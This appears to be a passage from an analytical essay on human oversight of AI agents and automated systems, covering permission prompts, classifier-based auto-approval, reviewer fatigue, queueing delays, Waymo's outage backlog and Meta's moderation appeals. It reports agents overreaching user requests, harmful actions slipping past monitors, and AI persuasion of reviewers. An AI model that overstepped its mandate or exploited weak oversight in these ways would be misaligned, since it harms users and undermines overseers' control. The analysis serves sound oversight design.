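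Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it reported no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does not block everything, as its 0.4% false-alarm rate on real actions in March shows, but "clearly dangerous" commands are probably easier for it to catch than the ambiguous ones, of which it had missed 17%.

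A human arbiter's lack of a stake may matter less than it seems. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be chance. For six of the seven types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the rest. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These are self-reports and correlations, and knowing about a problem presumably doesn't make anybody careless. But many people with a lot to lose evidently don't read the prompts closely.

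A small independent experiment gives a more favourable picture of human reviewers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

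That is far above 13.6%, but the tasks were very different. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which made them easier to read, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave people more reason to expect trouble. The actions were also milder. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example. Nobody had requested the call, but many users would welcome it, so some of the approvals weren't really mistakes.

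In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the actions first and escalated ten of them, including all seven that overreached. In the earlier formula, *f* and *r* were both 1. People still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, so the path stopped only 53.9%. Removing eight harmless prompts had not made people noticeably stricter. The groups were small, with 34 and 44 people, but the result is a reason not to assume that a short queue of well-chosen cases will get careful attention.

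A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For 56 of these actions, the person had said before the task began that the assistant should never do such a thing, but they approved 24 of them anyway. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, which is a reason not to treat reviewers' confidence as evidence that oversight works.

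### What happened in production

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

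These users had their own work at stake, which is an improvement on the experiment. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, and 63 of those contain serious harm. If it flags 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 of those contain serious harm, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Auto mode sessions can run for longer without a pause, so it wouldn't be surprising if they were flagged more often.

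Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure will do their riskiest work under manual approval. That alone could produce a gap at production-level severity. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that no one reviewed, because users can exempt whole classes of commands. Finally, a model did the grading. If it misses the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier, it will overlook some of what the classifier let through, which makes auto mode look safer than it is.

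So we can't tell from the comparison how much safer auto mode is, but nothing in it suggests that ordinary users catch much more than the testers did. Anthropic's advice about production infrastructure makes sense only if someone who chooses to review a change reads it much more closely than the testers read their prompts. Even then, switching to manual approval removes the classifier. For the most dangerous actions, it would be better to keep the classifier and also require a person's approval, so that either can block the action.

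### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, is one of several reasons people tend to supervise reliable machines badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It describes industrial plants where an operator watched the automatic controls and had to take over, or call a supervisor, when something went wrong.

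Bainbridge's argument starts from the fact that unused skills fade. An operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at controlling the plant, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone called in an emergency has to act on very little information. Bainbridge pointed out that calling a supervisor doesn't solve this, because the supervisor's skills fade too. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is odd to ask the operator whether those decisions are right.

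Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. She proposed an automatic alarm. An escalation trigger serves the same purpose, so a final arbiter who receives only flagged cases has less of this problem than a user who clicks through every prompt. The other problems remain. A user who sees 3 actions in 10,000, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, comes to each one unprepared.

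She recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She also recommended an automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

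Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and put it more strongly: "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and it produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than they can read them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, a tired reviewer's quick approvals reward whatever was easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The next model's output is then even harder to review carefully.

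They propose six kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Monitoring the reviewer | The organisation plants known errors ("canaries") and checks whether the reviewer catches them |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI |
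| Scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer is not somebody who benefits from an approval |

Canaries look especially useful here, because they directly measure the arbiter's catch rate and make dangerous prompts less rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, planting a canary in every 100 prompts makes the reviewer see a dangerous one about 11 times as often. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting it, but an organisation can avoid that by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it planted. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an employer could use this kind of monitoring to judge staff.

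Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how quickly agents erode people's skills. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation, and they call for researchers to evaluate the remedies. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it lasted only one session per person, and testers who missed five commands out of six near the start may simply not have been reading.

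### What the person needs to see

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3% of requests for a single permission.

The 13-fold gap between plans and permission requests suggests that people engage more with a question about what they want than with a line of code, but it doesn't show that they are 13 times as good at spotting danger in plans. Users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, and doing so is easy because the agent will write another, whereas few permission requests deserve a refusal. A plan can also leave out the harmful step, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

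Permission prompts often give the person approving them little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that in 31 of 290 incident reports, the user approved a command without being able to tell what it would do to their files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

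Showing people the effects of an action before they approve it seems to help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review, though they may just be more careful in general. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners judge an action by whether it fits the task, and suggests that approval prompts should also state whether the action can be undone.

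When a doctor's shift ends, the next doctor takes over patients they may never have met, much as an arbiter takes over a case. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared errors across 10,740 admissions before and after trainee doctors in nine hospitals began using a structured handoff called I-PASS.

| Outcome per 100 admissions | Before | After |
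| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unpreventable harm, which better communication shouldn't affect, hardly changed. Conversations took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. The study had no randomised control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so the improvement can't all be credited to the structure. Still, this is unusually good evidence that how one person passes a case to another affects how often things go wrong.

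I-PASS has five parts, and each has a plausible counterpart in an approval request. The hospitals did not test the adaptation in the right-hand column.

| Part of the handoff | Counterpart in an approval request |
| --- | --- |
| Illness severity | The worst likely result, and whether anyone could undo it |
| Patient summary | What the user asked for and what the agent has done so far |
| Action list | The exact action and which files, data or people it affects |
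| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what the agent will do after a refusal |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The reviewer says what they are about to approve |

The last part is the most demanding, and it makes sense only after lower layers have removed the routine cases. At 2.5 minutes each, the 720 boundary requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take 30 hours to review, while the three that reached a user would take less than eight minutes.

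Better information doesn't always change the outcome. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handoffs were still more complete 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions did not fall significantly. Reviewers can also misread the evidence they have. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed a defect, because they had run generic checks or had seen evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it. Asking reviewers to restate an action before it runs might expose some of these misunderstandings.

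### Ruling against a persuasive system

The agent requesting approval is the easiest choice to write the summary, but also the riskiest if it can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested how persuasive AI systems are in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, a person rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

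The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

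Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. People were also poor judges of whether the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

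Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but they didn't test any. Their participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, whereas an arbiter has a duty to check and can often look at the evidence. About half of the participants who initially opposed the proposal still didn't support it afterwards. So a person can rule against a persuasive system, but it would be rash to rely on that. The effects faded to 1.9 points after five to ten months, but this would be little help to an arbiter who had been persuaded to approve a deletion, because the deletion takes effect at once.

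Changing a line of text led testers in Anthropic's experiment to approve 86% of the dangerous commands, so persuasion probably isn't the main weakness of today's permission prompts. Persuasion matters more once a designer has fixed that problem and the arbiter is reading carefully, particularly if training on approvals has taught the agent what reviewers like to hear.

Limiting the length of the agent's argument would help only partly. Holding the AI to human length and speed cut its effect from about 14 points to about 10. Adding an opponent may do more, since people in Carro and colleagues' experiment benefited from a debate but not from a single advocate. In serious cases, the arbiter could read the basic facts and a critic's objection before the agent's argument.

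## Queues, fatigue and what happens while a case waits

An arbiter who reads every case carefully can still rule too late. The earlier formula accounted for this loss through *r*, the share of flags that reach the arbiter before the harm happens, and *r* depends on the queue.

Suppose one person takes cases in the order they arrive. If μ is the number of rulings the person can make in an hour and λ is the number of cases that arrive in an hour, then

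average time to a ruling = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

This time includes the wait and the review. The formula holds when cases arrive randomly and independently and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. The table applies it to a reviewer who averages five minutes per case, or 12 rulings an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a ruling | Rulings within 30 minutes |
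| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 95% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 63% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 22% |
| 13 | 100% | Keeps rising, as the backlog grows by one case an hour | Falls towards zero |

If a flagged activity continues during the wait and does its damage after half an hour, the last column is *r*. At 10 cases an hour, even a perfect arbiter would be too late for more than a third of the harmful cases.

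Going from 10 cases an hour to 11.5 is a 15% increase in work, but it quadruples the average time a case takes, including the wait. So if a reviewer is nearly always busy, removing a few cases can shorten delays a lot. When two reviewers receive 10 cases an hour each, combining their separate queues also cuts the average time from 30 minutes to about 16, because neither sits idle while the other has cases waiting.

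When a reviewer has little spare capacity, the backlog from a short surge takes a long time to clear. Suppose a reviewer handles 12 cases an hour and 30 an hour arrive for two hours, leaving a backlog of 36. When arrivals return to 10 an hour, the reviewer reduces the backlog by only two cases an hour and needs another 18 hours to clear it.

### Why AI systems ask for help all at once

The assumption that cases arrive independently is doubtful for AI systems. Copies of the same system have the same triggers, so an event that confuses one will probably confuse the others within minutes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that one way these systems can fail is for oversight to saturate faster than people can intervene.

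On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike that created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

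A car that has requested confirmation waits until somebody answers. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles operated in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage between noon and 11 p.m. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

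The average workload doesn't look overwhelming. Over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute, so if each had needed a one-minute check, roughly a dozen remote workers could just about have kept up. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. The workload estimate is rough, and the count of crossings leaves out cars that requested a check but never got across. Even so, the estimate suggests that the timing of the requests did more damage than their total number.

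Stalled cars can also create more work for the people trying to free them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from the day showed some robotaxis blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free particular cars first. He speculated that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could compound delays well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers trying to bypass the queue called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

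Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended service that evening. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a representative later said the company had waited because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. That is reasonable for one stalled car, but in a surge every trip that continues can add another request to the queue.

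Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. The confirmation rule dated from early deployment, when the fleet was much smaller, and the company began refining it for its current scale. It also started sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can proceed more decisively at dark signals. Both changes lower λ in the queue formula. They also mean that cars cross more intersections without human confirmation, which is safe only if the remote workers were mostly confirming what the cars would have done anyway. Waymo also promised better emergency planning and more training for first responders.

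Waymo's cars were involved in traffic jams again on 4 July 2026, though not necessarily for the same reason, and San Francisco's mayor asked the state for stricter rules during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in November, after its cars had caused backups on flooded streets, Waymo stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived. Stopping early is a costly way to avoid a surge, but it doesn't depend on anyone answering quickly.

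### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

A reviewer who falls behind can also catch up by reading faster. If 13 cases arrive each hour and the reviewer cuts the average review from five minutes to four, μ rises to 15 and the average time to a ruling settles at 30 minutes. An organisation that tracks only waiting times would see no problem, even if the reviewer had stopped reading the cases properly.

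Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how accuracy might fall as the reviewer's workload rises. In the model, a reviewer judges the first *C* cases perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability at case ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity *C* of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th case, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th on. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A language model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold was escalated to the simulated reviewer.

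| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A system that escalates too little lets dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer tires if it escalates too much. Turan penalizes the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, so if the reviewer never tired, the policy with the lowest total penalty would be to escalate almost everything.

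This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan says that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and calls for a study that fits the curve to real people. The high miss rates also reflect his choice of difficult actions and a scorer that handled them poorly.

The best escalation rate is well above the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% means sending 80 actions to someone who is unreliable after the first few dozen. This still works better than a shorter queue because the scorer is so weak that it would leave out many dangerous actions, some of which a tired reviewer would catch. So the model doesn't support keeping the queue short regardless of what it misses. With a better scorer, a designer could escalate less.

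The order of the queue matters too. On the same assumptions, a reviewer who received all 83 dangerous actions first would miss about 37% of them even if everything were escalated. That is a smaller share than at the best escalation rate in Turan's table. No real scorer could sort them that well, but even a rough ranking might help. Changing reviewers would help more. In the model, five people who took 25 cases each would catch every dangerous action, because a fresh reviewer never errs.

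That last prediction shows how far the model is from the human evidence. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so something like fatigue may be real, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events suggests that time on the task matters as well as the number of cases, but Turan's formula doesn't account for time or rest breaks. In Yan's experiment, removing eight harmless prompts didn't make people noticeably stricter. Reducing the workload may therefore prevent some decline without making reviewers careful.

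### Block, allow or pause

While a case waits, the system can block the action, allow it, or pause the whole activity. Blocking holds back only that action and lets other work continue. Allowing lets the action go ahead, and the system tries to stop or undo it later. Pausing stops everything in the activity, including parts that nobody has questioned.

The choice between blocking and allowing depends on what is in the queue. Let *p* be the share of waiting cases that are harmful, *H* the damage that a harmful one does per hour if it continues, and *D* the cost per hour of holding up a harmless one. Blocking is better if

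*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If 1% of flagged cases are harmful, as in the earlier example of auto mode's first stage, holding cases until review is the better default only if an hour of harm is worse than 99 hours of delay. A longer queue increases the expected harm from letting cases run and the expected delay from holding them by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which default is better.

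That holds only while both kinds of harm build up steadily, and often they don't. Deleting a database does all its damage in the first second, so allowing the deletion while the case waits is the same as no review, and *r* is zero. A delay may do no harm for an hour and then a great deal once a deadline passes. Irreversible actions are therefore the clearest candidates for blocking, even when most flags are false.

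Pausing an activity while its case waits is safe only if the activity can stop safely where it is. A car that stops in a junction is an obstacle. Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set minimum requirements for a safe stopped state. In his view, a car that waits for help in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably deserves a lower automation rating than one that keeps moving safely or finds a proper place to stop. Similarly, if a monitor pauses a software agent halfway through converting a company's customer records, half of them may be unreadable until someone rules on the case. It would be better to let the agent finish or reverse the current step first, unless that step is the dangerous one.

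A system can also change its default after a set time. In OpenAI's monitoring, the default changes from allowing to pausing after 30 minutes. This limits the harm from a slow ruling, but not the harm done in the first 30 minutes.

### Cross-check: leaving posts up until someone rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used both kinds of default for posts that its first layer judged to break the rules. The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's moderation decisions, described both in detail in its December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. The program was meant to prevent mistaken removals and had separate routes for prominent accounts and for everyone else.

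Meta kept a flagged post fully visible until review ended if it came from an account on the company's lists, which included politicians, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. A regional team reviewed the post first, then a more specialised team, and sometimes senior executives. A post could go through five reviews, counting the initial flag. Any reviewer could end the process by finding the post acceptable, so each added review gave a violating post another chance to stay up.

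| Measure of delay for listed accounts | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's target for the regional team, depending on severity | 12 to 120 hours |
| Average time to a final decision | More than 5 days |
| Average for posts from the United States | About 12 days |
| Average for Afghanistan and Syria | About 17 days |
| Longest wait in the data Meta supplied | 222 days |

Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views when they are new, so a ruling after five days comes too late to prevent most of the harm. In one case, the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent. It stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram.

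Meta ranked the queue by severity and said the posts that waited longest were of low severity. Good ranking can protect urgent cases even in an overloaded queue. If 13 cases an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 12, but the two most severe always interrupt other work, those two are finished an average of 1/(12 − 2) hours, or six minutes, after they arrive. The Board found it hard to understand how the Neymar post, on an account with more than 100 million followers, failed to reach the front.

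Leaving posts up kept legitimate ones online when they had been wrongly flagged. Higher reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of the flags on listed accounts, depending on the period, so the default mostly protected legitimate posts at the top of that range but mostly kept violating ones online at the bottom. The Board pointed out that Meta hadn't shown that it tracked whether the final decisions were more accurate, so some of the reversals may have been mistakes.

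For other accounts, an algorithm chose which flagged posts to send for a second review. These stayed up too, but only for two to four days. If no reviewer had reached a post by then, Meta applied the original decision, such as removal. Reviewers reversed 70% to 80% of the decisions they examined on this route. The posts they didn't reach probably included fewer mistakes, since the algorithm put likely errors nearer the front of the queue, but the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number.

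A shortage of reviewers thus kept violating posts from prominent accounts online for longer, but led to the removal of harmless posts from ordinary users. Regional teams also had to review the listed accounts first, so ordinary users got whatever capacity was left. A timeout limits the delay, but it also makes the first layer the final arbiter of every case that times out.

The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove severe violations while they waited for review and add enough reviewers to end the backlog. It told Meta not to clear the queue by having the algorithm select fewer posts. Waymo reduced its queue in roughly that way, by having its cars send fewer requests. If Meta had selected fewer posts, it would have removed more of them without a second review, and most second reviews on this route found a mistake.

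Meta replied that it already removed some extremely severe posts during the wait. It agreed to set time targets, plan for surges, and explore using the timeout for listed accounts when volumes spiked. It refused to base its treatment of new posts on past reversal rates, because that could presume guilt before review. This is a fair objection to treating people differently by region, but a default has to rest on some estimate of how often the flags are right, and past reversals are an obvious source.

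Meta reported that it had cleared the queues for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, resolution took 96% less time than in the second half of 2022. A cut of that size would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, however, and if those were the slowest, they would include any waits comparable to the earlier 222-day one. Turner (2025) wrote in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that by 2025 Meta was looking for ways to extend cross-check to more users and had invested further in a system that reviews some posts several times before a final decision.

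### How on-call teams limit the load

Engineers who run large online services have dealt with overloaded reviewers for decades. An automated alert pages whoever is on call, who has to respond within minutes at any hour. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift because finding the cause of an incident, fixing the problem and writing it up takes six hours on average.

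An engineer who reached the limit every shift would have no slack, and the queue formula shows that waits would then grow very long. Google therefore wants the typical shift to have no incidents. A limit of two would be too low for approval requests, which take minutes rather than hours, but the limit could be worked out the same way. If a careful review takes five minutes and a person can spend two hours a day on reviews, they can do at most 24 a day properly, and the target should be well below that.

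Response times also depend on the harm a delay can do. A service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so Google typically expects a response within five minutes for urgent systems and 30 for less urgent ones. Some teams have a second engineer on call, who receives any page the first one misses. An approval queue could likewise pass a case to another reviewer after a few minutes without an answer. This would cover for a reviewer who is asleep or busy, but it would help little in a surge like Waymo's, when the second reviewer has a full queue too.

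Google's engineers also try to remove alerts that don't deserve anyone's attention. Every page should require immediate action that the system can't take without a person. Google's *On-Call*, a later guide, recommends running a new alert in test mode for about a week, for example by having it email its author instead of paging anyone. The team then uses the number of alerts to predict how much of its limit the new one would use up, and decides together whether to adopt it. A designer could test a new escalation trigger the same way before it sends cases to a reviewer.

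When one fault sets off several alerts, Google groups them so that the engineer receives roughly one per incident. Grouping seems especially promising for AI systems, since copies of a system tend to escalate the same problem at the same time. If 200 cars escalate cases about dark traffic lights in the same district, one person could rule for the whole district, with exceptions for unusual junctions. Waymo's update on power cuts does something similar by giving every car the same information about the outage in advance. The drawback of a single ruling is that a mistake applies to all 200 cars.

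The later guide also calculates when fixing a cause takes less time than handling its alerts. If a fix takes 120 hours and each page takes four, the fix breaks even after 30 pages. In extreme cases, engineers may "give back the pager", which means the service's developers have to answer its alerts until they have made it reliable enough. Most escalation paths for AI have no equivalent, so a team that ships a badly tuned trigger can fill other people's queues without having to handle the extra cases itself.

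All this guidance is based on experience rather than experiments, and Google's example of an overloaded team, with five incidents per shift, is hypothetical. Google also warns against too little work. It wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who lose touch with a system become overconfident or underconfident and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. Engineers also practise by acting out recent incidents, and the company tests its response to disasters in an annual exercise.

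### Planted test cases

Drills show whether people know what to do when they know they are in a drill. To check whether they pay attention during routine work, an organisation can plant cases with known answers in the normal queue, like the "canaries" that Mitchell and colleagues propose. The reviewer can't tell which cases are planted, and approving one has no effect except that the approval is recorded.

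The share of planted dangers that a reviewer catches is an estimate of *u*, the share of timely flags that the arbiter upholds. An organisation could estimate the curve that Turan had to assume by planting dangerous cases early and late in a shift, and in short and long queues. It would need about 100 planted cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *u* from 90% to 75%. Ten reviewers who each received one planted case early and one late in every shift would provide 100 of each in ten working days.

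The organisation should plant harmless cases as well, because a reviewer who refuses everything would pass a test that contained only dangerous ones. The dangerous cases also have to resemble real ones. If they come from a few obvious examples, reviewers may learn to recognise those examples without getting better at judging real cases.

Planted cases also take up time in the queue. For a reviewer who can make 12 rulings an hour and receives 10 real cases, adding one planted case for every 20 real ones raises the average time to a ruling from 30 minutes to 40. At 11.5 real cases an hour, the same addition brings arrivals to just over 12, and the backlog never clears. An organisation should therefore count planted cases against the reviewer's limit and plant most of them in quiet periods, when they also give an underused reviewer some practice. It should still plant some in busy periods, because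 tests run only when reviewers are fresh won't measure the decline they are meant to detect.

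## Appeals and disputes raised for advantage

The designer of an escalation path chooses most of its triggers, but the person affected by a ruling decides whether to appeal it. Which cases reach the top then depends on what people stand to gain, what they know and what an appeal requires of them. The figures on this are unusually good for content moderation, because European Union law requires platforms to publish them.

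### The route of an appeal

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Automated systems made 81% of those removals. A user who objects can complain to Meta, which typically decides within an hour. If Meta upholds the removal, the user can go to an outside dispute body or a court, and sometimes to the Oversight Board. People who reported a post that Meta left up can also complain and appeal.

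Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act set the main rules. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and explain the outcome either way. Under Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them by automation alone.

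It's unclear how much human work that requires. A 2024 post on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog argues that staff could supervise the system without examining every complaint, and that examining them all might take an enormous amount of labour. But the act's preamble calls for human review where platforms use automation. For Facebook, the labour doesn't look enormous. Its three largest groups of complaints came to about 8 million in six months, or 44,000 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 185 people working eight-hour shifts, though hard cases would need longer.

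Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any certified body outside the platform. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one such body works. Filing is free. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. A decision takes 65 days on average. If the platform hasn't sent the content after 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default.

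Under Article 23, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, platforms "shall suspend" the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, for a reasonable period and after a warning. Suspension is mandatory, although platforms have to judge each case individually. Meta reported no such suspensions on Facebook in the first half of 2025.

The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta, but very few people get one. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

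### Reversals that nobody contested

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The table breaks down Facebook's complaints and adds figures from outside bodies and from Tumblr, whose owner, Automattic, publishes them in *Appeals by Reporters*.

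| Who decided, and about what | Period | Cases | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, removed content | January–June 2025 | 2,253,559 | 35% |
| Facebook, closed accounts | January–June 2025 | 3,802,328 | 23% |
| Facebook, reported content left up | January–June 2025 | 1,942,363 | 10% |
| Tumblr, users' appeals without duplicates | July–December 2025 | 7,423 | 47% |
| Outside bodies, three large platforms | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
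| Appeals Centre Europe, content it reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

The last row leaves out most of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions. The centre closed 10,285 cases that year and ruled for the user in 88% of them, but 7,378 of those rulings were defaults in which the platform never supplied the content. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Only the other 2,907 cases were decided on the merits.

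The centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up, but 35% of the account suspensions. If it had overturned default cases at the same rate as reviewed cases of the same type, users would have won roughly 47% of all cases instead of 88%. That estimate is uncertain because the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions.

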